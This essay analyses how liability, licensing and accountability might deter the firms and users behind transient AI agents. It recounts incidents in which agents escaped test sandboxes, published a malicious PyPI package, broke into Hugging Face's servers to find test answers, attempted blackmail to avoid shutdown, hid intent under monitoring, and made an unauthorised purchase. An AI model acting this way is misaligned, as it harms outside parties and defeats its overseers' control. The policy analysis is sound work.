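# Deterring the people behind short-lived AI agents: liability, licensing and deniability

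## Why a short-lived agent cannot be deterred, and who can be

Deterrence means preventing harmful acts by threatening a penalty, such as criminal punishment, a fine, damages or the loss of a job. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that receives a task in plain words and takes its own steps to finish it, such as running code, sending messages or changing files on other computers. Many agents exist for only one task. A copy of the model starts, works for minutes or hours, then ends, with no stake in what happens afterwards. The prospect of later punishment gives such a copy, called a transient agent, little or no reason to hold back.

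No threat can deter the agent, but the people behind it have something to lose. Redirected deterrence means threatening those people so that they prevent the agent from doing harm. Its hardest test is a harmful program that an agent releases once and nobody can recall.

### What a threat needs in order to work

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds that of spending the same time and resources on something else. In the simplest version, the threat of punishment deters when p × S is greater than G, where p is the chance of punishment, S is the loss it imposes and G is the gain from the act. A $10,000 fine with a one-in-twenty chance of conviction is an expected loss of $500, which is enough to deter a theft of $400 but not one of $600.

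The formula assumes that the offender can foresee that the act may bring a penalty. It also assumes that S is a loss to that particular offender, who must therefore have something a court can take away, and that the offender will still exist when the penalty takes effect. Lawmakers rarely need to check these assumptions for adult humans.

In practice p seems to matter more than S. The criminologist Nagin concludes from the research in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension deters better than the severity of the punishment. In one randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail got people to pay overdue fines, but young offenders in Florida did not measurably reduce their offending when they turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. Certainty may matter more partly because an arrest brings shame before family and loss of work, whatever the sentence. These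 studies concern individual humans and apply only loosely to companies. Still, they suggest that raising the penalty may not make up for a poor chance of finding the culprit.

### How a transient agent fails the conditions

A short-lived agent comes closest to meeting the condition of foresight. Language models can describe the penalties for computer crime on request, and they sometimes assess their own conduct too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which one of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5, had to break into a fictional firm's computers. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the model real access. It published a malicious package, a bundle of code for others to install, on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, the model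 wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that everything was simulated and went ahead. Its remark was about whether the act was acceptable and did not mention possible consequences for the model.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) coded 18 AI incidents from 2026 and found nothing that corresponds to classical deterrence, which requires an actor who anticipates a sanction. It did find hints that observation matters, since Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outsider would see its answers. However, the sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and an agent deterred by a threat would have produced no incident to code.

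Having something to lose is a harder condition for an AI system to meet. DeBardeleben (2026) observes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect. Prison cannot deter it either. Better prediction does not help, because a system can foresee what will follow from its actions and still have no personal future to lose. Reputation might deter agents in markets where they carry a track record from job to job. But *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of such markets, finds that reputation disciplines an agent only if misconduct destroys enough value to outweigh the immediate gain. An agent may also drop a damaged identity and re-enter under a new one, though it must then rebuild demand. A short-lived agent will not last long enough to carry a track record.

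Of the conditions for deterrence, survival until the penalty falls is the one that a short-lived agent fails completely. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household in 2030 whose AI assistant starts a swarm of agents to speed up the home internet connection. Three months later the FBI comes to the house to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, but the small agents that probed the routers no longer exist. In the formula, S is therefore zero for the copies that acted, and raising p or the statutory penalty leaves the product at zero.

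Some scholars think that machines are better candidates for deterrence than humans. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, consider a trading program that maximises profit. If the program counts sanctions as costs, and the expected sanction exceeds the gain from manipulating the market, it will trade lawfully. Arbel and colleagues likewise expect a competent agent to refrain from a harmful act when the legal response would, on balance, set back its goal. Neither argument requires the machine to feel fear, and the reasoning looks sound for a trading program that runs for months with money in its account. But the penalty must affect a goal that the agent is still pursuing, and an agent told to repair one piece of software has finished before any court hears of the matter. The threat of a later fine could still deter an agent whose goals include its user's welfare, because a fine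 on the user would count as a failure of the task. But somebody has to train or instruct the agent to weigh such things, and the threat then works through that person's choice.

### The model outlasts the copy

However, only the copy disappears. The developer still has the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produced and that every copy runs on. The developer can retrain the model or withdraw it from use, which might count as punishment.

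Retraining or withdrawing a model is often a good response. DeBardeleben classes it as engineering feedback because an update changes a product, whereas a sanction on a human works by changing the future of the person who acted. In criminology, Nagin similarly separates deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents crimes by physically holding the offender in prison. Withdrawing a model resembles incapacitation, and retraining alters what later copies do. Neither influences the copy that is deciding now whether to publish a package, unless the prospect of what will happen to the weights changes its choice.

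Whether punishment can deter copies of a model depends on whether each copy has its own goals or all of them share one. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty is indifferent to Anna, punishing Anna will never restrain Betty, and retraining a model for what one copy did may fail as a deterrent for the same reason. If all copies instead pursue one shared goal, they lose nothing when a single conversation ends, but a threat to the weights might deter every copy.

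The evidence on whether AI agents can be deterred is thin and not very encouraging. In some simulations, models have attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. This suggests that under certain conditions they act as if their continuation mattered, but the threat did not produce the restraint that a deterrent is supposed to produce. DeBardeleben warns against deliberately building a strong drive for self-preservation into agents, because they might resist shutdown or conceal their defects. Penalties during training carry a related risk. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which models penalised for "bad thoughts" in their visible reasoning hid their intent and went on misbehaving. They conclude that every measure aimed at the model is really a duty of its developer, whom a court can threaten.

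### Releases that nobody can recall

A release puts code or an agent onto outside systems, after which nobody can recall it. The worst kind involves self-propagating code, which copies itself from machine to machine without further human action. Each machine it reaches becomes a new source, so deleting the original does not stop the spread.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic discovered the episode only in a later review of 141,006 evaluation runs. As far as Anthropic reports, the package did not copy itself. If it had, those 15 machines could have kept spreading it after PyPI removed it.

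Punishment achieves little after such a release. A court may order somebody to compensate the victims, but it cannot recall the copies. A fine may make a careless driver safer on later trips, but a transient agent will never make a second release, and the first can do all the harm. Any deterrence therefore has to work before the release, on someone who expects to be around afterwards.

### The people who remain

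The developer is the firm or person that trains or substantially modifies the AI model. The deployer builds the model into a running service or agent and gives it access to tools. The user gives the agent its task. One firm may fill more than one of these three roles, as when an AI company sells a coding agent built on its own model. A principal is any person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts.

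Suppose a freelance programmer asks a coding agent to get a client's software running on all forty of the client's machines. A start-up sells the agent as a service, with internet access and permission to run commands, and a large AI developer supplies the underlying model. The installation fails because it calls for a package that does not exist. The agent writes the missing package and publishes it on a public registry. To reach all forty machines, it adds a routine that copies the package to any computer it can log in to. The software now runs, the agent reports success, and its session ends after twenty minutes, but the package keeps copying itself to strangers' computers.

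Nobody asked for that, but the developer could have tested the model for such shortcuts, the start-up could have required a human's approval before anything went to a public registry, and the freelancer could have withheld some of the login details. All of them will still exist next year, with money or customers to lose. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law of AI should concentrate on people and organisations like these, because AI programs are technologies that humans use, not responsible actors. A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law similarly holds that the only candidates for punishment are humans who delegate carelessly or fail to build in a mechanism for legal compliance. Some proposals would sanction agents directly. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A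 Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, compare this to arresting a ship under maritime law when its owner is out of reach, but they have in mind long-running agents with memories.

### Liability, licensing and accountability

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. Under negligence, the start-up pays if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by letting agents publish code unattended when it should have known the danger. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Under vicarious liability, one party answers for a wrong that another commits while acting for it, as an employer does for an employee. Ayres and Balkin extend this reasoning to AI, arguing that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care. In theory, a firm that expects to pay will take precautions as long as they cost less than the damages they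 avoid.

Most serious crimes also require mens rea, a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Nerantzi and Sartor give the example of someone who takes another person's bicycle for a ride, which is theft if they intend to keep it but not if they plan to return it shortly. In the coding agent's case, no human meant the package to spread, and perhaps nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. A "hard AI crime" is conduct by a machine that would be criminal in a human and for which no person is criminally culpable.

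Licensing works earlier than liability because it requires an authority's permission before an activity begins, and the authority can refuse or withdraw that permission. A licensing body could have barred the start-up from selling agents with open access to public registries, whereas a court would have had to wait until the damage was done.

Accountability is broader than either. As DeBardeleben uses the term, it means that a person's use of authority is attributable to them, open to review, and has consequences for them. A manager who has to explain the runaway package to the board, and may lose their job over it, is accountable even if the firm never pays damages.

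### What a redirected penalty must get through

A penalty on a person deters an agent's act only if that person could have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree, under a law that can punish only Wal-Mart. The company might have screened or supervised better, but it seldom knows of such plans and cannot watch every employee all the time. The start-up is in the same position when it cannot predict what its agents will do and lacks the resources to check each step.

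Someone must also be able to find the person. If the package carries no trace of the session that produced it, p falls towards zero for the freelancer, the start-up and the developer. On Nagin's reading of the evidence, a heavier penalty would be a poor substitute for a higher p.

Next, a court must be able to hold that person at fault, or apply a rule, such as strict liability, that does not require fault. Three parties each contributed to the release, none intended it, and each can blame the other two.

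Finally, the person must be able to pay. A defendant who cannot pay the full damages a court could award is judgment-proof. A freelancer with $20,000 in savings faces about the same financial loss whether the package causes $1 million in damage or $1 billion.

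## How a penalty on a firm is meant to change what its agents do

A penalty on a firm is meant to give it a reason to spend money beforehand, so that its agents are less likely to do harm or never start. Economists who study accident law have a simple model of when a firm will spend that money.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose a firm sells coding agents. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them will publish a package that copies itself to strangers' computers and does $1 billion of damage. For $400,000 a year, the firm could have its staff approve everything before the agents publish it, which would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000.

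Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls a precaution efficient if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Here the expected harm falls from $1 million a year to $500,000, so society gains $500,000 for an outlay of $400,000. The firm, however, has a financial reason to count only what it would have to pay itself. It buys the precaution if

C < q × Δp × D

where C is the cost of the precaution, q is the chance that a court holds the firm liable once the harm has happened, Δp is the fall in the probability of harm, and D is the damages the firm would actually pay.

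If q is 1 and the firm would pay for all the damage, the precaution saves it 1 × 0.0005 × $1 billion, or $500,000, in expected liability, so the firm buys it. If q is only 0.5, perhaps because victims often cannot trace the package, the expected saving falls to $250,000 and the firm does not buy the precaution, although the danger is the same. The break-even point is a q of 0.8, where the expected saving equals the precaution's cost of $400,000.

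D may also be smaller than the harm. Courts sometimes leave out losses that are hard to measure, such as a shop's lost profits after a fire, and some legal doctrines cap damages for losses that nobody could have expected. The firm may also run out of money. If it could pay only $700 million, the precaution would save it $350,000 even at a q of 1, and the firm would again skip it.

Even when the formula works perfectly, it does not produce the greatest possible safety. Suppose a second round of approvals would cost another $400,000 and cut the risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. That would save at most $250,000, so the firm declines, which is the right decision by Shavell's definition.

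When injurers pay only with probability q, the textbook remedy is to raise the damages. Shavell shows that damages of 1/q times the harm restore the proper incentive. At a q of 0.5, the coding firm would owe $2 billion for a $1 billion accident, and the precaution would again save it $500,000. Shavell would apply this to a company that dumps toxic waste at night, but not to one whose accidents everybody notices. The remedy works only if the defendant can pay the larger sum, which is doubtful for harm on this scale.

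The formula also gives a firm a reason to lower q, its chance of being caught, unless the law separately penalizes concealment. Without the approval step, the firm's expected liability is $1 million a year when q is 1. If deleting its agents' logs halved q, the firm would save $500,000 a year, as much as the approval step saves, and would spend almost nothing to do it. The approval step would then be worth only $250,000 a year to the firm.

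Herbosch (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI agents in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*. A company may not invest more in safety before a launch if it expects liability claims to cost less than the extra precautions. Herbosch adds that companies often weigh ethics and reputation too, which the formula omits.

Concern for reputation deters a firm most when its victims are its customers. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) describes how, in April 2025, a customer-service bot at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, falsely told users that each subscription covered only one device. Many subscribers cancelled, and the company apologised, gave refunds and promised to label AI-written replies without a court order. Shavell's analysis explains how this can happen. If customers can see how risky each firm's product is, they pay less for the dangerous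 ones, and firms take proper care even without liability. Strangers whose computers are infected by a self-copying package can't put this pressure on the firm because they aren't its customers, so protecting them depends more on liability.

### What the money can buy

A developer can train its model on better data and test it for known kinds of misbehaviour. A deployer can withhold tools and passwords that the task does not need, or block the agent from the open internet. Either can run its tests on machines with no outside connection, which is what Anthropic meant to do in the exercise that ended with a malicious package on PyPI. They can also pay for monitoring that halts an agent when it tries something forbidden, or forgo the agent's profit by not deploying it.

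The firm has to make all of these choices before the agent acts. Even monitoring, which operates during the run, must be installed beforehand. The penalty can therefore work even though the agent has no future to protect and cannot foresee a lawsuit. An agent without the password to an account on the public registry cannot publish from that account, whatever it knows about the law. Shavell gives a similar example with a human worker. An employer who is liable for spills can buy a tanker truck with a double-walled container, which makes a spill less likely even if the driver is no more careful.

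But precautions can fail. In February 2025 Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards OpenAI had built in to prevent such purchases. Haykel takes the case as a sign that agents may cause harm even when nobody has been grossly negligent. It also shows that the formula is hard to apply in practice, because a firm has to estimate Δp before it buys any safeguards, and a new kind of agent has little accident history. A firm that overrates its safeguards may buy the wrong ones and believe it has dealt with the risk.

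### Negligence, strict liability and how much a firm does

The calculation so far assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that took due care pays nothing. American courts use the Learned Hand test as a rule of thumb: a defendant is negligent if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. The approval step costs $400,000 and prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so a firm that skips it is negligent.

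This can make negligence the stronger incentive. At a q of 1, a firm that skips the approval step expects to pay $1 million a year in damages, and a firm that adopts it expects to pay none. The step therefore saves $1 million under negligence but only $500,000 under strict liability. At a q of 0.5, it saves $500,000 under negligence, which is enough for the firm to adopt a step it would reject under strict liability. The break-even q is 0.4 under negligence, compared with 0.8 under strict liability. Shavell makes the general point that because liability jumps when care falls below the required standard, damages somewhat smaller than the harm can still be enough to induce care.

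The advantage assumes that a negligent firm pays for all the harm from its accidents, including accidents that would have happened even with the approval step. If courts charge the firm only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, the saving falls back to $500,000 times q. The value of q may also be lower under negligence, because a court must establish what care was reasonable and what the firm actually did, in addition to the harm and who caused it, which are all that strict liability requires.

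Some kinds of care are very hard for a court to observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. The equivalent here might be how attentively staff read the agents' requests before clicking "approve". A negligence standard can require an approval step but can hardly require staff to concentrate on it. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to care whether they concentrate, because the firm pays for accidents caused by inattention. Courts can also wrongly find careful firms negligent, and firms that fear this tend to spend more on care than it is worth.

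The two rules differ more clearly in how much of a risky activity they allow. Suppose the firm earns $600,000 a year from letting agents publish packages, before paying for safety or damages. The approval step costs $400,000 a year and leaves $500,000 in expected harm, so the activity costs society $900,000 a year. Under negligence, the firm pays only the $400,000, makes a profit of $200,000 and continues. Under strict liability, at a q of 1, it expects to pay the full $900,000 and stops.

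Shavell concludes that a negligence rule leads to too much of an activity, because firms that take reasonable care do not pay for the harm they still cause. Their prices therefore leave out that harm, and customers buy too much. The problem grows with the danger that remains after reasonable care. This is a good argument for strict liability where agents could release self-propagating code, particularly since starting another thousand copies of an agent costs so little. A court hearing a negligence claim will usually consider how carefully the firm ran its agents, but seldom whether it should have run so many.

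But the argument assumes that a firm's revenue reflects the good its product does. Herbosch doubts this for young technologies. Early use of self-driving cars, for instance, may help make later ones safer, but today's buyers will not pay for that benefit. If developers had to pay for all the harm and could charge for only part of the benefit, they might give up worthwhile projects. Herbosch therefore sees a strong case, in some situations, for society to bear part of the risk. This is more persuasive for a medical tool with a known error rate than for an agent with unsupervised access to a public registry, because the agent's possible losses are much larger and fall on people who never chose to use it.

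### Paying for what somebody else did

Much of the economics of vicarious liability carries over to AI agents. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, compares the rule with personal liability, under which the worker alone pays. If the worker could pay any judgment, and the worker and employer could bargain easily, it would hardly matter which rule applied. An employer and a lorry driver could agree in their contract who would pay for a crash, and the wage would adjust.

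Whether the law holds the worker or the firm liable matters when the worker cannot pay. Personal liability then gives the worker too little reason to be careful and makes the business look more profitable than it is, because the business leaves out a cost equal to the unpaid part of a judgment multiplied by the probability of that judgment. Firms may even prefer penniless workers for dangerous jobs. A software agent is an extreme case, because it normally owns nothing. If the law held only the agent responsible, the coding firm would have no expected liability, and strangers would bear the whole $1 million a year. Vicarious liability moves that cost back to the firm.

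Whether vicarious liability, which holds an employer liable for harm a worker causes, makes the worker behave better depends on the employer's influence over the worker. *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1988) treats observation as the simplest way to exert that influence. An employer who wants a barricade around a building excavation can order workers to put one up and then check that they did. If watching is too expensive, the employer can still use promotion, pay and the threat of dismissal, provided the worker wants to keep the job. Where behaviour is hard to observe, or the worker doesn't want to stay, the employer has much less influence and may only be able to sue the worker afterwards to recover the damages. Vicarious liability may then reduce care, because the worker can expect the employer to pay.

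Promotion and dismissal give a short-lived agent no incentive, and it has no money to recover. Observation looks more promising than it does with people, because a deployer can record every command an agent runs. But someone or something still has to read the records in time, which did not happen in the PyPI incident. A firm can also control agents in ways that no employer can control a human. It can test the same model on thousands of trial tasks before giving it a real one, and if it finds a fault, it can take a tool away from every copy at once.

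A business can also influence another by refusing to deal with it. Shavell notes that a lender who is liable for a borrower's accidents may withhold the loan. Similarly, an AI developer that expected to pay for a start-up's accidents could refuse to supply its model until the start-up had proper safeguards.

Sykes considers whether the business causes the wrong, as well as whether it can influence the worker. Suppose a service-station attendant botches a repair and a car crashes. The station fully causes the wrong, because the repair would not have happened if the station did not exist and the attendant were out of work. If the attendant beats his wife, and would do so with or without the job, the station does not cause it. Sykes thinks that vicarious liability is probably inefficient if the business does not even partly cause the wrong and cannot make it less likely. But if the business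 fully causes the wrong, it should pay even if it cannot influence the worker, because otherwise it will operate on too large a scale.

By that definition, a firm would seem to be the full cause of most harm done by agents it starts, since a program that nobody runs does nothing. Liability could therefore reduce harm by leading the firm to run fewer agents, even if it can neither predict nor steer them. Sykes gives a reason to hold the firm liable even if a competitor would have run the same agent anyway. Suppose a worker has a 10 per cent chance of doing $10,000 of harm when unemployed and a 20 per cent chance when working at either of two department stores. Each store should count $1,000 as a cost of hiring him, although he would be just as dangerous at the other. If neither store did, both would hire too many people like him. This argument concerns what the law should do, not whether courts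 would now treat an AI system as an employee.

### Evidence from criminals and from manufacturers

All of this assumes that people and firms respond to expected penalties roughly as the formula predicts. In the formula, doubling the chance of liability has the same effect as doubling the damages, but Nagin found that certainty matters more than severity to individual offenders. One study in Nagin's review looked at California's "three strikes" law, which threatens people who have two convictions for serious felonies with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among people with two such convictions than among people who had been tried for a second serious felony but convicted of a lesser offence. The threat did reduce arrests, but imprisoning people for so long probably cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth. In Richmond, Virginia, much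 longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun violence.

More police on the street had clearer effects. In a randomised experiment, roughly doubling patrols in high-crime places reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin also recounts that robbery rose sharply after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944. Fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less.

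These findings cast some doubt on multiplying damages by 1/q. But a company with lawyers and accountants might behave more as the formula assumes than a robber does, and evidence from manufacturers is more relevant.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. They matched mass lawsuits over defective devices with the companies' applications to the US Food and Drug Administration to sell new devices. During a lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the company was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category. The effect on competitors in that category was about half as large. Other categories were unaffected, and applications recovered from around the second year after the litigation ended.

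Lawsuits are not random, so the companies that were sued might have been the ones already in decline. The study tested for this in several ways, one of which used a quirk in FDA reporting. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency let manufacturers report many malfunctions and injuries to a database that it did not publish. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but unpublished ones did not. The study used this difference to isolate the effect of litigation and again found fewer new devices. This also shows fairly directly what determines q, since whether a manufacturer was sued depended partly on whether lawyers could find out about the harm.

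The devices also seem to have become safer. Problems reported with devices introduced during a lawsuit were less likely to involve injury or death than those reported with earlier devices, and the share fell further for devices introduced afterwards. Companies also filed more safety patents during the litigation. However, the authors did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could measure how severe the reported problems were but not how likely a patient was to be harmed. Doctors may also have stopped using these types of device on their sickest patients.

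New products did not return until the lawsuits were over, however long that took, which is awkward for the theory. The authors suspect that some companies were delaying improvements on purpose. A redesign can serve as evidence that the original was defective, and lawyers advise clients to think carefully before making one during a case. An AI developer facing a lawsuit could have the same reason to delay fixing a model still in use.

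The few large studies available do not support the common complaint that liability discourages innovation in general. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore that found large American firms paying more for liability insurance also spent more on research, though this is only a correlation. In their own earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting declined in states that reduced doctors' liability, compared with states that did not. A plausible explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, and manufacturers invent it for them.

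An important exception began in 1990, when Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. This alarmed suppliers of materials for all kinds of implants, and many left the market. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because the lawsuits were about those. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others, while patenting by the polymer suppliers did not measurably change. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit to patients from avoiding implant failures. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they played no part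 in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Liability drove DuPont and the other suppliers out of the implant market, because implants brought them little revenue and leaving was cheaper than making the market safe. The authors expect that suppliers to small AI and robotics companies could react in the same way. If a large AI developer had to pay for any harm a start-up's agents caused, it might stop selling to start-ups. That would prevent some dangerous releases, but also many useful products.

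The medical evidence probably overstates how well liability would work against releases of self-propagating code. A patient with a failed hip implant can usually learn who made it, and device makers see enough injuries and lawsuits to know roughly what an unsafe product will cost them. But a firm with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a catastrophic release could skip precautions for decades and never face a claim.

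## A test case: the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The agents existed only for the test, so no later penalty could matter to them, but OpenAI was rich and easy to find. Almost every practical condition for redirecting deterrence to the firm was in place, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI will have to pay anything.

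### The test and the break-in

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and had left off the filters that normally block attacks, to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The test gave the agents no direct access to the internet.

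Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the firm's models before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. The agents rarely gave up, and some that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere.

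OpenAI had several warnings. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first unintended internet access to May, and one of the firm's teams noticed some of it around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity disabled some of OpenAI's internal software. The firm made repairs and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that served the test environment and got out again.

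The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 10 and 13 July they got into its systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They shared what they found on an improvised message board, so a discovery could outlast the session of the agent that made it. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but put finding a solution first. Others refused to take part. Much of the effort was pointless, because most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grading program required. OpenAI later worked out that they had wrongly believed the program would also check how they found it.

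Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders, then made the break-in public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack from a swarm of short-lived virtual computers, but it did not know which model had powered the agents. It reported the incident to law enforcement and asked its users to change their access tokens as a precaution.

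By OpenAI's own account, one of its security alerts led it to the agents on 19 July. It connected them to Hugging Face the next day, told the company and made its role public on 21 July. California, which later sued, gives a different account. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Even by OpenAI's own account, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert.

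Hugging Face had a full log of the attack but could not yet name the attacker when OpenAI came forward. Its investigation was only days old and might eventually have found the culprit, but OpenAI's choice to disclose its role sharply raised Hugging Face's chance of holding somebody liable.

### A victim that did not want to sue

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim to damages. On 31 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that the attack was a crime but that the company did not want to go to court. He described Hugging Face as a "tiny startup" of about 200 people without the legal resources for a court fight (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). The company asked OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing power to help its community build cyber defences. It is not known whether OpenAI agreed. In September the chipmaker Nvidia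 agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

The economic model bases the chance of liability on evidence and legal rules, but that chance also depends on whether the victim wants to sue. Hugging Face already worked with OpenAI and may have had more to gain from its goodwill than from a judgment. A private settlement can still deter. A firm that hands over $100 million in computing power to avoid a lawsuit has paid for its accident, and probably paid more than a court would have awarded for a break-in of this size. But the size of such a settlement depends on what the two companies want from each other, and it may not reflect the danger the firm created for everyone else.

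Instead, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the suit's central allegation that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in either knowingly or through wilful blindness. The group relies on California's computer-crime statute and on a new state law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI acted autonomously. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the suit "completely without merit".

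LASST was not a victim of the hack, so it needs some injury of its own in order to sue. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which looks like a weak point in its case. The group is asking for an injunction rather than damages. This court order would forbid OpenAI to access other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through its agents. It would do little to penalize OpenAI for the July breach, but a second breach would violate the order. That could be a real threat to a company that plans to keep testing dangerous models.

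Much of the complaint draws on OpenAI's own technical report, published in August. Firms that expect their disclosures to be used against them in lawsuits have a reason to publish less about future incidents.

### The state of California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the firm of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance (conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community). In the complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he argues, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

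Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of them to the public. The larger figure counts losses of control reported by OpenAI, not separate break-ins.

The state wants court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalty would be $400,000. OpenAI has been spending more than that each day on a review of what its agents did. A court might count far more violations, since the state also complains of misleading statements to the public, and giving up profits could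 cost OpenAI much more than the penalty. But nobody could have estimated the total in advance with any confidence, and a firm needs at least a rough estimate if the threat of liability is to guide its spending on safety.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the state's claims by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and none appears to have ruled in either California's suit or LASST's by early December 2026. The attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, have also demanded information from OpenAI about the hack.

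### Federal officials

A criminal case looks unlikely. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested at a congressional hearing that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That would leave out OpenAI, which wanted a test score. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. The FBI had not announced any investigation at the time. Federal hacking law requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and former prosecutors disagreed about whether a reckless test could meet that standard.

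Officials who spoke about civil liability were tougher. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers that he opposed the exemption from liability that he said AI laboratories were asking for. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, objected to describing agents as actors with "wills and desires of their own". He compared agents to tools and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*.

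Ferguson also said reviews had shown that the systems carried out the instructions they were given. This is only half true of the July breach, because OpenAI told its agents to solve a test, not to attack Hugging Face. Another of his statements fits the breach better. Arab48's *واشنطن تفتح تحقيقًا في مخاطر وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Arabic account of Reuters reporting, reports him as saying that companies may be liable if they direct agents to carry out cybersecurity tests that end in real break-ins.

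At the end of September the commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. It has not announced a result yet. Ferguson has suggested that the commission's power to act against companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers, which would make it riskier for them to keep quiet about a breach.

These statements suggest that the company could face orders and have to make payments, but that its employees are unlikely to go to prison. An engineer deciding whether to stop a test run therefore probably faces hardly any personal risk from prosecutors compared with the risk from the employer.

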